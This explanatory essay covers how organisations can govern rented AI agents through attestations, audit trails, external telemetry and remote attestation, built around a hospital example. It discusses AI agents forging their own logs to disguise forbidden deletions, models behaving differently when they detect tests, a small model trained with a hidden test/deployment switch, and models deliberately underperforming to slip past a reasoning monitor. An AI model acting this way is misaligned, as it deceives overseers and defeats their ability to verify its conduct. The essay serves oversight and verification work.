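# Governing systems through attestations, audit trails and external telemetry

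## What does it mean to govern a system by evidence instead of control?

Indirect governance means holding a system to a rule by demanding evidence of its conduct and attaching consequences to that evidence, without controlling its internals. People use it for systems they are responsible for but cannot run. Nuclear inspectors count fuel in other states' plants, and environmental agencies measure exhaust from engines whose software they did not write. Medicine has long used it too. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) observes that before a physician prescribes a controlled drug, institutions require a verified patient record, a drug-interaction clearance and a valid registration, each from a separate source, but do not monitor the physician's deliberation.

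The same approach now extends to artificial intelligence. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, argued that anyone who deploys an AI system should have to prove that it performs as claimed, and keep proving it for as long as the system is in use. This is harder for the growing number of organisations that rent a system than for companies that build their own.

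### A hospital and a rented agent

Suppose a hospital rents an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan a task, act on other software, look at the result and act again. The agent drafts discharge letters and corrects errors in the patient record system. It runs on the vendor's servers, and the contract bars the hospital from seeing the code or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what the model does. The hospital must still ensure that the agent never deletes or exports patient records.

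To control the system directly, the hospital's engineers would have to read the harness, the code that turns the model's outputs into actions, and confirm that no path through it leads to a delete command or an outside address. They would have to understand the model well enough to predict its response to an unforeseen instruction, and be able to retrain it if they disliked the prediction. They would also have to decide when the software changes, since checking one version is of little use if the vendor can install another the next day. The hospital can do none of this, and can do little more than cut the connection.

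The hospital should withdraw the agent's permission to delete records, but that handles only the easiest case. An agent that corrects records has to be able to write to them, so it can still destroy an allergy list by overwriting it with a blank. Export is even harder to prevent. The agent has to read a record to summarise it, and if the agent is rented, that means sending the text to the vendor's servers, where the hospital's permissions don't apply.

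### Why the internals are out of reach

Three obstacles stand between the hospital and the inside of the agent, and each has a different remedy.

One reason an organisation may lack control of a system is that somebody else owns it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, say an organisation has "unilateral reach" when it governs every agent in a system, and loses that reach once other organisations' agents take part. The hospital's vendor sets its own priorities and update schedule. The vendor may not have full reach either. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, distinguishes the developer who trains a model from the deployer who serves it to customers, and the vendor may well be renting its model from a developer that has no contract with the hospital. A large hospital group could sometimes solve this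 problem by buying the software outright or bargaining for a say over updates.

Confidentiality is separate from ownership, because an owner can open its system to inspection and still own it. A vendor that refuses is usually protecting trade secrets. The remedy is either an inspector whom both sides trust or a test that does not require revealing the secrets. *Computation, not weight access* (2026) reports such a test, in which a language model with a calculator audited clinical prediction networks only by querying them, so a vendor would not have had to disclose its weights. The model chose a reference case, searched for departures from it, measured them and described them in plain language. The result is modest, because a few lines of ordinary code did as well once a person knew what kind of problem to look for. Prediction networks are also easier to audit than agents that take actions.

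The last obstacle is technical opacity, which would remain even if the vendor disclosed everything. An engineer can print out every weight in a large neural network and still be unable to say what the network will do in a new situation. The agent's written reasoning doesn't reliably solve this problem. In *Accessed, never disclosed*, Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026) collected the reasoning that medical agents produced while deciding whether to fetch patients' identifying details, and they caution that such text does not establish why a model actually made its decision. The text was also difficult to classify. The two language models they used as raters agreed only 54% of the time on the category in which the model recognised that the information was protected and fetched it anyway.

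Opacity matters more than the other two obstacles because it affects the vendor too. A vendor can truthfully report which software it has installed, but its promise that the model will never export a record is a forecast about something it does not fully understand.

### Three kinds of evidence

The hospital could instead ask for an *attestation*, which is a statement, signed by an identifiable person or device, that something is or was the case. A vendor's officer might sign a certificate that the agent's software contains no function for sending records to third parties, or a processor might sign a report of the program it is running. The hospital would then have a claim about systems it cannot inspect, and somebody to hold to that claim. The claim could still be false because, as Salfeld-Nebgen notes, checking a signature establishes who signed, and the signer may be wrong or compromised.

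An *audit trail* is a time-ordered record of actions, kept so that someone else can reconstruct what happened. The hospital's audit trail would list which account opened, changed or removed which record, and when. US hospitals should already have part of this, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems holding electronic patient data.

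The experiment by Lee and colleagues gives good reason to keep such a record rather than take the easier option of reading the agent's answers. They planted unique marker strings, called canaries, in 100 synthetic patient records and ran 374,000 trials with five language models. In the relevant trials, the clinical task did not require the patient's identity, but the model could call a tool that returned it. Under the strictest of four written policies, three of the models still called the tool in 1.3% to 6.7% of trials. In roughly 48% to 93% of those calls, the final answer contained no canary, so a reviewer who saw only the answers would have had no sign of the access. The other two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made no unnecessary calls under that policy.

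These percentages do not predict rates on an ordinary ward, because Lee and colleagues framed most requests to provoke the behaviour. Under the strictest policy, the hidden accesses occurred only when the user's message overrode the policy or claimed an approval without substantiating it. But the point about where to look does not depend on the exact rates, because a competent clinical answer usually has no reason to contain an identifier, whether or not the agent fetched one.

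*External telemetry* is data collected by equipment or parties that the governed party does not control. The hospital's network gateway could measure how much data leaves the building, when, and to which address. A night-time transfer of several gigabytes to an unfamiliar server would stand out even if it were missing from the vendor's logs.

These categories overlap. The access log of the hospital's record system is an audit trail, and because the vendor neither writes nor stores it, it is also external telemetry. A log that the agent keeps about itself is only an audit trail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) emphasizes this difference and advises buyers who hear "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the agent does not write.

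In the hospital's case, the three kinds of evidence cover different things. The record system's log covers deletions, and the gateway covers transfers out of the hospital's own network. Neither covers the vendor's servers, which may hold copies of whatever the agent has read. There, the hospital depends on attestations and on logs that the vendor keeps. *AI Identity* (2026) reports that no standard format for sharing audit records between organisations has yet been broadly adopted, so comparing the vendor's logs with the hospital's own may take some work.

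### The four parts of a regime

Evidence can govern a system only if someone is bound by a rule, someone checks the evidence against that rule, and someone acts on the result. The *governed party* is the system, or the organisation running it, whose conduct the rule concerns. Here that means the agent and its vendor. The penalties have to fall on the vendor because, as Reid and colleagues point out, deterrents such as dismissal and liability do not apply to an agent. The *verifier* checks the evidence, and might be the hospital's security team or an outside auditor. The *relying party* acts on the result but may not have seen the evidence. It could be a hospital board deciding whether to renew the contract, an insurer or a regulator. A hospital that does its own checking is both verifier and relying party.

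Any such regime needs four parts: a rule stated in observable terms, evidence, someone who checks it, and a consequence.

Nobody could check the claim "The agent never deletes or exports patient records" as it stands. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when four things are fixed in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it (with a named writer for each), and the procedure for reaching a verdict. For the hospital, an auditable version might read: "Under version 3 of the policy, between 1 and 31 March, the agent's account deleted no patient record and overwrote none without the system keeping the earlier text, and no patient data went from the agent or the vendor's servers to any address outside an agreed list." The record system's log settles the part about deletion, and the gateway log and the vendor's outbound log settle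 the part about export.

This precision narrows what a claim covers. In Zhao's worked example, a firm says that a person approves every external email, but the precise version covers only emails with attachments sent in a single month. The hospital's version likewise omits a nurse who copies the agent's summary into a private message. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide which omissions are tolerable, and should probably do so before the vendor does.

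Zhao allows three verdicts. One authenticated violation is enough to *contradict* the claim. To *support* it, the verifier needs evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Anything else leaves the claim *undecidable*. If the log for 9 March vanished in a storage failure, the verifier cannot tell whether the agent deleted anything that day. A vendor with something to hide would therefore prefer a lost log to an incriminating one. Zhao treats the loss as a separate record-keeping failure, and a sensible contract would attach a penalty to it. Zhao built the case as a teaching example and has not tested the method on a live agent. Even when the records survive, the verifier can rely on them only under certain assumptions about their integrity, such as who wrote them, who could have changed them and whether they are complete.

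The law on patient data in the United States has a gap because it requires hospitals to get promises from their vendors but not to check that they are kept. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy statute, a hospital may let a vendor handle patient data only after obtaining what Boston University's *Administrative Requirements* calls "satisfactory assurances" in a contract. The contract is evidence of a sort, and breaking it has consequences. According to *Is a covered entity liable for the actions of its business associates*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, a hospital that learns of a material breach must take reasonable steps to cure it. If those fail, it must end the contract or, where that is not feasible, report the problem to the department. But the same guidance does not require hospitals to monitor their vendors, so a hospital may never learn of a breach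 and never have to act on it.

HHS recognises that current security rules do not require anyone to verify the vendor's safeguards, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. Its *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, issued in December 2024, would require vendors to verify their technical safeguards at least once every 12 months, through a written analysis by an expert and a written certification that the analysis is accurate. That would be a proper attestation with some checking behind it, but software that may change every week might be checked only once a year. Hospitals cannot count on it yet, because HHS has put off the final rule until July 2027, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026).

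### When evidence suffices

Evidence *suffices* when the regime built on it deters, catches or reverses violations often enough, and early enough, for the harm at stake. A rough formula makes the parts of this definition visible. Let *N* be the number of violations a year that would occur with nobody watching, *d* the share that the regime deters, *c* the share of the remaining harm that catching a violation averts, and *h* the harm of one violation. The harm left over is then

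*R* = *N* × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *c*) × *h*

and the evidence suffices if *R* is low enough for the people who bear it.

In a hypothetical case, the agent would wrongly erase 20 records a year if left alone. To avoid losing the contract, the vendor fixes the faults behind half of these errors. The hospital compares the log with the database each night and restores nine of the other ten records, so one a year stays lost. Restoration is realistic because the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires hospitals to keep "retrievable exact copies" of electronic patient data. HHS proposes that hospitals have procedures to restore certain lost systems and data within 72 hours. That is soon enough for an old billing record, but an unconscious patient whose allergy list has been erased can't wait that long.

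The same regime does much worse for exports. A hospital can restore a deleted record but cannot undo the disclosure of an exported one, so *c* falls close to zero and ten exports a year go through. Catching an export still has some value, because the hospital can cut the connection before the next one, but a single transfer may contain the records of every patient the hospital has ever treated. The hospital must therefore rely almost entirely on deterrence, which works only on faults that the vendor knows about and can remove, and technical opacity makes both conditions doubtful. For harms like this, the hospital will probably also want a gate, a control that refuses an action unless the agent first presents the required evidence.

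The stakes also determine how much evidence is worth collecting. Reid and colleagues note that a higher failure rate may be acceptable where the potential harm is minor, and that the same failure can justify very different controls in two deployments. They add that agents act at machine speed, so a fault can spread through a system before a person can step in. A weekly log review that is adequate for a human clerk might also suffice for an agent that only books appointments, but fail badly for one that edits prescriptions.

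How much evidence is enough also depends on how hard the governed party tries to evade the rule. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI models in use, and found that fifteen already rely on technology in commercial production. But they are ready only for cases where the deployer cooperates and users have low to medium capability. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgement, although a second rater who scored seven of the mechanisms gave five the same score and differed by one point on the other two. The hospital's vendor wants its contract renewed and has customers to lose, so the hospital can reasonably accept evidence that a treaty partner facing a hostile government could not.

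## What must be true of the observed surface?

Suppose the hospital's auditor opens the record system's log for March and finds 1,206 entries under the agent's account, all of them reads or updates. The auditor wants to conclude that the agent deleted nothing. That conclusion depends on seven assumptions about the *observed surface*, which is everything about the agent that the hospital can see, including its statements and outputs, the logs and the network traffic. Each assumption can fail separately, and a log that meets six of them may still be useless.

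### Seven assumptions

*Origin* means that evidence comes from the person or device it names. If the agent shared an account with a nightly maintenance script, the auditor could not tell which of them made the 1,206 entries. A hospital engineer can test origin by trying to submit an entry in the agent's name from another machine, which the system should refuse.

An entry must also match the event it describes, a property called *fidelity*. Some software logs a command when it arrives, before the database has carried it out, so the log may show a correction that never happened. The engineer can check this by running a scripted series of reads, edits and deletions on dummy records and comparing the entries with the script.

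*Persistence* means that the entry is still there, unchanged since it was written. It can fail without anyone intending harm. An administrator might tidy the log, or the system might overwrite the oldest entries when the disk is full. To test for persistence, the hospital can give an outsider a short digital fingerprint of the log every day, then recompute the fingerprint at audit time and compare the two. Hash chains use the same idea to tie each entry to the one before it.

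*Completeness* means that every relevant act is recorded. It fails if, for example, a repair tool can change the database without going through the logging software. Counting the records is a partial test. If the database held 41,000 records on 1 March and staff added 300 during the month, it should hold 41,300 at the end, and a count of 41,298 would mean that two records had disappeared without a log entry. The count would not detect a record that still exists but is now empty.

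*Independence* means that the governed party does not control every channel through which the verifier learns about its conduct. Two logs can look independent but share a source, for example if the vendor's software feeds both. The hospital can give a test team the agent's permissions and ask them to try to falsify each record. Any record they falsify should not count as independent.

If the hospital examines only some of the agent's conduct, it also needs *representativeness*, meaning that the conduct it observes resembles the conduct it doesn't observe. If an audit always covers the first week of the quarter, the agent could behave differently that week. The hospital can test for this with unannounced audits on random dates. A difference between announced and unannounced weeks would suggest that the announced weeks are unrepresentative. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that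 they are representative, since the agent might recognise both kinds of audit.

Good test results do little to rule out this failure. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) simulated agents crossing a bridge over lava, with 100,000 attempts per agent in each setting. One agent was always careful, while another was careful only where it saw guardrails. Every test layout had guardrails, and the two agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time. In a second setting, where half the layouts had no guardrails, the always-careful agent failed 0.024% of the time and the other failed 48.381% of the time. Santos-Grueiro built the second agent to behave this way, so the results show how large a gap a test can miss, but not how common such gaps are.

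The last assumption is *discrimination*, which means that compliance and violation look different to the verifier. The assumption fails if the log records both a corrected allergy list and an erased one as an "update", even if every entry is signed, accurate, unaltered and present. To test for this in a blind trial, the engineer either corrects or erases a dummy list, and the auditor has to work out which from the log alone.

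### Completeness and the reference monitor

The standard way to achieve completeness in computer security is to send every act through one checkpoint. Digital Guardian's *A Tribute to a Change Agent* credits the idea to James Anderson, a contractor whom the US Air Force commissioned in 1972 to develop security standards for shared computers that processed both classified and unclassified information. His report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), is the usual source for the *reference monitor*, a component that stands between programs and data, allows or refuses each access, and records it in an audit trail.

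Every access must go through the reference monitor, no program may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify that it works. If a program can bypass the monitor, a missing log entry doesn't show that no access took place. If a program can tamper with the monitor, the existing entries aren't reliable evidence either. And if the monitor is too big to check, the people relying on it have to trust that it meets the first two requirements.

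The hospital's record system is close to a reference monitor for the records it stores, as long as no repair tool or administrator's shortcut bypasses it. It does not protect the copies on the vendor's servers. A second language model that watches the agent might notice things that a simple log misses, but it fails the requirement that a monitor be small enough to verify, because a large neural network is too opaque. It is probably better to keep a simple monitor on the path to the data and have the model read the monitor's log.

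The same requirement appears in work on agents that run computer networks. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) want every level of autonomy to come with gates that the agent cannot bypass. Their survey found comparatively strong evidence for agents that only read data and diagnose faults, but much less complete evidence for agents that change configurations, where an act that monitoring misses is likely to do more harm.

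### When an observation can settle a rule

The requirement of discrimination has a simple mathematical form. Let *S* be the set of things the system might do, and let *V* be the part of *S* that breaks the rule. Let *o* be the observation map, which takes each act *s* to what the verifier sees, *o*(*s*). The verifier can check the rule only if there is no violating act *s* in *V* and no compliant act *s*′ outside *V* for which

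*o*(*s*) = *o*(*s*′)

If an innocent case and a guilty case can produce the same evidence, the verifier must give both the same verdict, and a verdict of either innocent or guilty will be wrong for one of them. The honest verdict is then the one Zhao calls undecidable. If no two such cases produce the same evidence, a verifier who knows what evidence each case produces can sort the possible observations into those that indicate innocence and those that indicate guilt.

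In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Mahran (2026) builds a general theory of evaluation on this idea. Mahran describes an observer by a *partition*, which divides all possible situations into cells. The observer can tell two situations apart exactly when they are in different cells. Any judgement based on what the observer perceives must therefore be the same for every situation in a cell, so a rule is checkable when no cell contains both a compliant and a violating act.

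When the other assumptions fail, more acts also fall into the same cell. If an administrator could have removed entries, a log that shows no deletions fits both an innocent month and one in which someone deleted records and then removed the log entries. The hospital should therefore work out which acts it might confuse by examining how its logs could actually fail, rather than relying on the manual's description of them.

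The hospital can repair a mixed cell by improving the observation or by changing the rule. It could, for instance, make the database keep the old text whenever the agent overwrites it. Or it could forbid the agent to update allergy lists at all. Every such update would then be a violation, so the auditor could check the rule without knowing what the agent wrote, but the hospital would lose a useful service.

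### Several channels, one of them controlled

A verifier with several channels can tell two acts apart if at least one channel shows a difference. Mahran calls the channels' combined partition a *join*, and proves that a new channel adds something only if it separates a pair of acts that no existing channel separates. In one of Mahran's examples, a judge marks worked solutions by reading only the final answer, so the judge cannot tell sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same answer. Adding a second judge who reads only the reasoning would fix this, but a longer marking scheme for final answers would not.

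The hospital's harder problem is that the agent may control one of the channels. Mahran says that a party controls a channel when it can make that channel show any reading it likes while the others go on showing the truth. Suppose the party does *s* and wants the verifier to believe it did *s*′. Mahran proves that it can succeed exactly when two things hold:

- every channel it does not control gives the same reading for *s* and *s*′
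- the channel it controls gives different readings for them

If the controlled channel also gave the same reading for a violation and a compliant act, the verifier couldn't tell them apart even if nobody lied. So the verifier can still check a rule after losing a channel only if the remaining channels can distinguish every violation from every compliant act.

Suppose the hospital's rule against deleting records also covers blanking out their contents and destroying their backups. The agent's own log describes each act in words. The database log records the type of operation but not yet the text that changed. The network record includes the destination and size of each message but not its contents. Backups are kept on a separate server, which the database log doesn't cover.

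| What the agent does | Rule | Agent's own log, if truthful | Database log | Network record | What the hospital can tell if the agent can write its own log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects an allergy list | Allowed | "Corrected list" | Update | Short message to database | Correction or blanking |
| Blanks an allergy list | Forbidden | "Blanked list" | Update | Short message to database | Correction or blanking |
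| Deletes a whole record | Forbidden | "Deleted record" | Delete | Short message to database | Deletion of a record |
| Deletes a backup copy | Forbidden | "Deleted backup" | No entry | Short message to backup server | Deletion of a backup |

If the agent's log is truthful, the hospital can tell all four acts apart. If the agent can write whatever it likes there, the hospital can no longer tell correcting from blanking, because the agent can blank the list and write "Corrected list", and all three records will agree. The agent can't hide the deletion of a whole record this way. The database log would still show a deletion, and no act in the table produces both that and "Corrected list" in the agent's log.

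The evidence for the deleted backup is more fragile, because a new permission can weaken it even if nobody alters a log. The hospital can detect the deletion only because the agent has no permitted reason to contact the backup server. If the hospital later allows the agent to look up old files there, a permitted request could produce the same short message, and the hospital could no longer tell from the network record whether the agent had deleted a backup.

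Keeping the old text in the database log would help with the blanked list, but adding a second network recorder would not, because it would show the same short message as the first.

Mahran's result holds only under two conditions. One is that the verifier compares the channels and rejects any combination of readings that no single act could produce. If the hospital's IT department keeps the database log, the vendor sends its own log to the ward, and nobody compares the two, the agent can also delete whole records without being caught. A hospital can easily make this mistake by buying three kinds of monitoring without assigning anyone to compare them.

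The other condition is that the channels the party does not control stay accurate whatever it does on the channel it controls. An agent that could flood the database log until it dropped entries would break this condition. Interference can also expose the party, since an attempt to falsify one record may leave a trace in another.

Mahran's theory also treats observations as exact. In practice, clocks drift and networks lose packets, so a verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, and a careful cheat can probably hide within that tolerance. The theory doesn't specify which acts the hospital should list, and an act that nobody thought of could share a cell with a permitted one.

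A language model produces both its written reasoning and its final answer, so the two are not independent channels. Mahran cites an experiment by Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) in which models deliberately underperformed on tests while a monitor looked for answers that didn't fit the reasoning. Among the successful attempts to underperform, the monitor approved 2% to 6% when the models did not know about it, and 16% to 36% when they did. Comparing the two texts therefore caught most of these attempts, perhaps because a model that alters its reasoning tends to alter its answer too, but it was much less reliable when the models knew about the monitor. A log that the model can't write to is a better second channel.

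### What behaviour cannot reveal

A hospital board might want to know both what the agent did last month and whether the model is *aligned*, meaning disposed to act as intended in every situation, including those nobody has tested. Santos-Grueiro argues that finite behavioural tests cannot establish alignment.

The argument compares two hypotheses about how a model would act in every possible interaction. A test covers only a finite number of interactions. If the hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the test but differ somewhere outside it, each possible test result has the same probability under both, so no analysis of the results can favour one over the other.

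The proof is valid, but it assumes most of its conclusion, because one of its premises is that such a pair of hypotheses exists. Another premise, that models can behave differently when they detect a test, makes the worry more realistic but is unnecessary, since any untested question on which the hypotheses disagree would do. The practical question is whether the sinister hypothesis is at all likely for a model that somebody has actually trained. We can't tell from the test results, but we might be able to tell from how the developer trained the model.

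Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on about 1,500 examples to print one label when its opening instructions announced a test and a different label when they announced real use. The model printed the right label every time on prompts it had not seen before. Santos-Grueiro infers that ordinary training methods do not reliably remove such switches. That seems too strong, because this model was explicitly trained to switch. The experiment shows that a model can have such a switch, but not how often a model would acquire one by accident.

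The switch was also sensitive to wording. When Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements, the model printed the right label in 459 of 2,880 cases and no valid label in two thirds of them. Only one of the 1,440 reworded announcements of real use produced the label for real use. A tester who varied the wording would have noticed that something was wrong, but might not have found out what the model was hiding.

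The same paper contains a result that is more useful to a verifier, because it limits how far behaviour in tests can differ from behaviour in real use. Suppose a session is equally likely to be a test or real use. Let *I* be the amount of information that everything the model can observe gives it about which one it is in, measured in nats, a unit like the bit. Let *V* be the largest gap, over all kinds of action, between the probability of that action in a test and its probability in real use. Then

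*V* ≤ √(2 × *I*)

If the model can learn nothing about whether it is in a test, *I* is zero and it must behave the same way in and out of tests. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the two probabilities can differ by at most 20 percentage points, and the true limit may be lower. For the formula to guarantee a gap of at most one in a thousand, the tester would have to reduce *I* to 0.0000005 nats, which is probably far less than anyone could demonstrate. Realistic tests help, but this bound gives little assurance about rare and serious violations.

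*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) makes a related argument about honesty. It calls a model honest if it gives the right answer when a question has one and declines to answer otherwise. Its example is a question about what a Dr Yamamoto concluded in a 2021 study that may or may not exist. A model that works from the question alone will behave the same way whether or not the study exists. To be reliably honest in both cases, it would have to answer more than half the time and also decline more than half the time, which is impossible.

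This argument doesn't apply to a model that can look up the study, so Mason and Anand's second theorem addresses how a model learns. It assumes a supervisor who sees only the model's text and lacks the resources to check whether the study exists. An answer about the study then earns the same reward whether it is true or invented, so the model doesn't learn from the reward to tell the two cases apart. Adding judges doesn't help if each one sees only what the previous judge passed on, but a judge who goes back to the original material might help.

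This result depends heavily on how much effort checking takes. A catalogue search can often settle whether a study exists, and Mason and Anand's best system includes one for citations. The proof also considers only the rewards for answers that nobody can check. If a supervisor rewarded the model for declining to answer where checking is easy, the model might also decline to answer harder questions, and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

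The experiments also do not show that text is worthless as evidence. Mason and Anand gave 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, to four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then compared ways of choosing which answers to check.

| How the answers to check were chosen | Accuracy when checking 10% | Accuracy when checking 30% |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 75.8% | 75.8% |
| By length of answer | 79.2% | 87.6% |
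| By the model's internal uncertainty | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| By internal uncertainty, with a lookup for citations | 81.1% | 91.8% |

Most of the improvement at the 30% level came from checking at all, and counting words was enough to choose the answers fairly well. The models' stated confidence was misleading but still informative, because it was higher when they were making things up. It scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on a scale where guesswork scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1, so a verifier who treated high confidence as a sign of fabrication would score between 0.64 and 0.72.

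Mason and Anand's stronger point is that a developer can train a model to remove clues like these from its text. They expect internal uncertainty to be harder to fake, but they leave open whether deliberate training could defeat it. The models also showed little internal uncertainty when they invented citations, which misled Mason and Anand. The hospital would learn more about the model from measurements of internal uncertainty, but these would come from the vendor's servers and so fail the assumption of independence. As Mason and Anand acknowledge, only the system's owner can decide to release them.

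### Rules about acts

The hospital can still check its rule about deletions despite both results, because that rule concerns acts. Whether the agent deleted a record on 9 March does not depend on what it would have done in some other situation. A sound database log is enough to settle the question, even if the model is misaligned and happened to behave. Santos-Grueiro accepts that tests can find violations within the situations they cover. If the hospital records everything the deployed agent does to its database, the record covers every situation that matters to the rule, so the hospital no longer has to worry about whether the situations covered are representative.

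This reply covers much of what regulators and customers need, but it works only once the agent has acted. Before then, the hospital has to decide whether to connect the agent, and that decision depends on a forecast of its behaviour. A poor forecast may be tolerable for deletions, which the hospital can reverse, but the limits on behavioural testing apply in full to exports.

Rules about what a model is *able* to do are also hard to check. Suppose the vendor certifies that its model cannot write malicious code, citing a test that the model failed. Mahran shows that a model which can make every distinction a weaker model makes could, in principle, copy the weaker model's behaviour exactly. No behavioural test, however hard, would then tell them apart. Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but failing one shows that it lacks the ability only if the model was trying to pass.

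Mahran does not claim that real models will conceal their abilities this well, and a clumsy imitation can be caught. Changing the model may also help. Mahran cites experiments in which researchers exposed hidden abilities by adding random noise to a model's weights or by training it further. The hospital can't do either to a model it rents. It would do better to ask for a rule such as "the agent's account runs no code on hospital machines", because it can determine from those machines' logs whether the rule was followed.

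## How does an attestation work, and what does it leave unproved?

The hospital depends mostly on attestations for anything that happens on the vendor's servers, and it might receive either of two very different kinds. One is a certificate in which an officer of the vendor states that the hospital's requests go to version 4.2 of the model, behind version 3 of a safety filter. The other is a report of the code that a processor in the vendor's data centre has loaded, signed with a key inside that processor.

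The officer's certificate is reliable only if the officer is honest and well informed, and an officer who signs in January may not know what an engineer installs in March. Model cards, the summaries of training data, intended use and test results that developers publish with their models, have a similar weakness. *AI Identity* points out that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in service is the one the card describes.

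The processor's report does not depend on the vendor's honesty, provided that nobody has tampered with the processor, but it covers much less than a signed statement from one of the vendor's officers. A processor can measure which bytes it loaded, but not whether the vendor trains its staff or keeps a second copy of the data in another building. An officer can sign a statement about either, so a sensible contract would ask for both documents. To rely on the processor's report, the hospital also has to trust the chip maker's signed assurance that the chip measures correctly.

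### Remote attestation step by step

In *remote attestation*, one computer proves to another what it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334, an informational document rather than a binding standard.

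The machine that produces the evidence is the *attester*. The verifier and the relying party have the same jobs as in any other regime, but the verifier also needs information from two other roles. An *endorser*, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the machine can measure and sign properly. A *reference value provider* supplies the measurements that an approved machine should produce. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

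The attester usually contains a *trusted execution environment*, often called an enclave. This is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can run code shielded from the machine's owner and sign a report of what it runs. The component that measures a program has to be separate from it, because a program that measured itself could report whatever its author liked.

Suppose the hospital acts as its own verifier and checks one of the vendor's servers:

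1. The hospital sends a *nonce*, an unpredictable number that it has never used before.
2. The server's hardware supplies a *hash* of the loaded code, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the code changes.
3. A secret key held in the chip signs the nonce and the hash together.
4. The hospital compares the hash with an approved value, and checks the key against the manufacturer's certificate.

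If *n* is the nonce, *h* the hash and *K* the chip's secret key, the hospital receives

*r* = Sign(*K*; *n*, *h*)

and accepts it only if *n* is the number it sent, *h* is on its approved list, and the signature matches a public key that the manufacturer has certified. Without the nonce, the vendor could replay a report from last year. Without the approved list, it could send a genuine report about the wrong software, and without the certificate it could invent a key on a laptop and sign anything.

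Real machines measure themselves in layers. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a program in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then does the same for the core of the operating system. Nothing measures that first program, so the hospital has to trust the manufacturer about it.

The nonce shows that the chip signed after the hospital sent its challenge, but the measurement itself may be much older. If a server measured its software when it started in March and an intruder took it over in June, it could still answer a challenge in July with the clean measurement from March. According to the *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, attestation at launch is well established, but continuous attestation while a program runs "remains largely undefined". A draft that MITRE (2026) released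 for public review in July would add evidence about the running system to the evidence about the hardware and the software image.

A hospital may lack the expertise to appraise this evidence, and Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to bring in a specialist verifier. Under the *background-check model*, the server sends its evidence to the hospital, which forwards it to the verifier and gets a result back. Under the *passport model*, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to the hospital and anyone else who asks. A vendor that wants to keep its software details private will probably prefer the passport model, because only the verifier sees the evidence. The hospital then has to decide how old a signed result it will accept.

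### Proving which model answered

Suppose the hospital wants proof that version 4.2 of the model, with version 3 of the filter, wrote a particular discharge letter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that would provide most of that proof, and adding a filter is straightforward.

The vendor starts an enclave from a software image that includes the filter and applies it to every answer. The enclave generates a new key pair and puts the public key into its signed report. After checking the report, the hospital encrypts its request so that only this enclave can read it. This stops the vendor from using a genuine enclave to answer the challenge while a different machine handles the request. The enclave then loads the model's weights, hashes them, and stops if the hash is not the approved one. If the hash matches, it runs the model, filters the draft,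 and returns the letter with a signature over the hashes of the weights, the request and the answer.

If every check passes, the hospital has proof of three things:

- *This code.* The filter and the weights were the ones whose hashes the hospital had approved.
- *This machine.* The signature came from a genuine chip by a known manufacturer. It doesn't show where the chip is or who owns it.
- *This moment.* The enclave produced the letter after the hospital sent its nonce.

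An attestation does not show that the code is safe. A hash identifies a filter but doesn't show whether the filter works, so somebody still has to read its code and test the model, and behavioural tests have their own limits. *AI Identity* describes a similar limit in the credentials that identify a running program, which authenticate "the container and not the content". The same weights can also give different answers to the same question, so an approved model's good record doesn't establish what it will write next.

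The proof also does not cover requests that other machines served. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them and run many instances, so a vendor could serve attested answers to customers who ask for them and use a cheaper model, or no filter, for everyone else. The hospital can protect itself by refusing any answer without a valid report. A regulator responsible for all the vendor's customers does not have that option, because valid reports do not show whether the vendor also served requests without them.

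The inputs may also be wrong. If the record system attaches another patient's blood results to the request, the enclave will sign a letter based on those results, and every check will still pass.

Attestation could still be a large improvement for the hospital's rule against exports, because the hospital's own records don't cover the vendor's servers. The hospital can use attestation to check the vendor's promise not to export patient data if it encrypts the data so that only the enclave can read it, and if a reviewer whom both sides trust has confirmed that the enclave's code can't send the data anywhere else. An agent is harder to confine than a program that only writes letters, since any tool that lets it send a message could also let it export patient data.

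### Safety tests inside an enclave

Attestable Audits applies the same method to safety testing. A developer wants to keep its model's weights secret, and an auditor wants to keep its questions secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass. Both encrypt their material and send it to an enclave whose software they have checked. The enclave runs the test and publishes a single overall result in a public log, along with a signed report that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model, the enclave that serves it can show that the published result belongs to that model.

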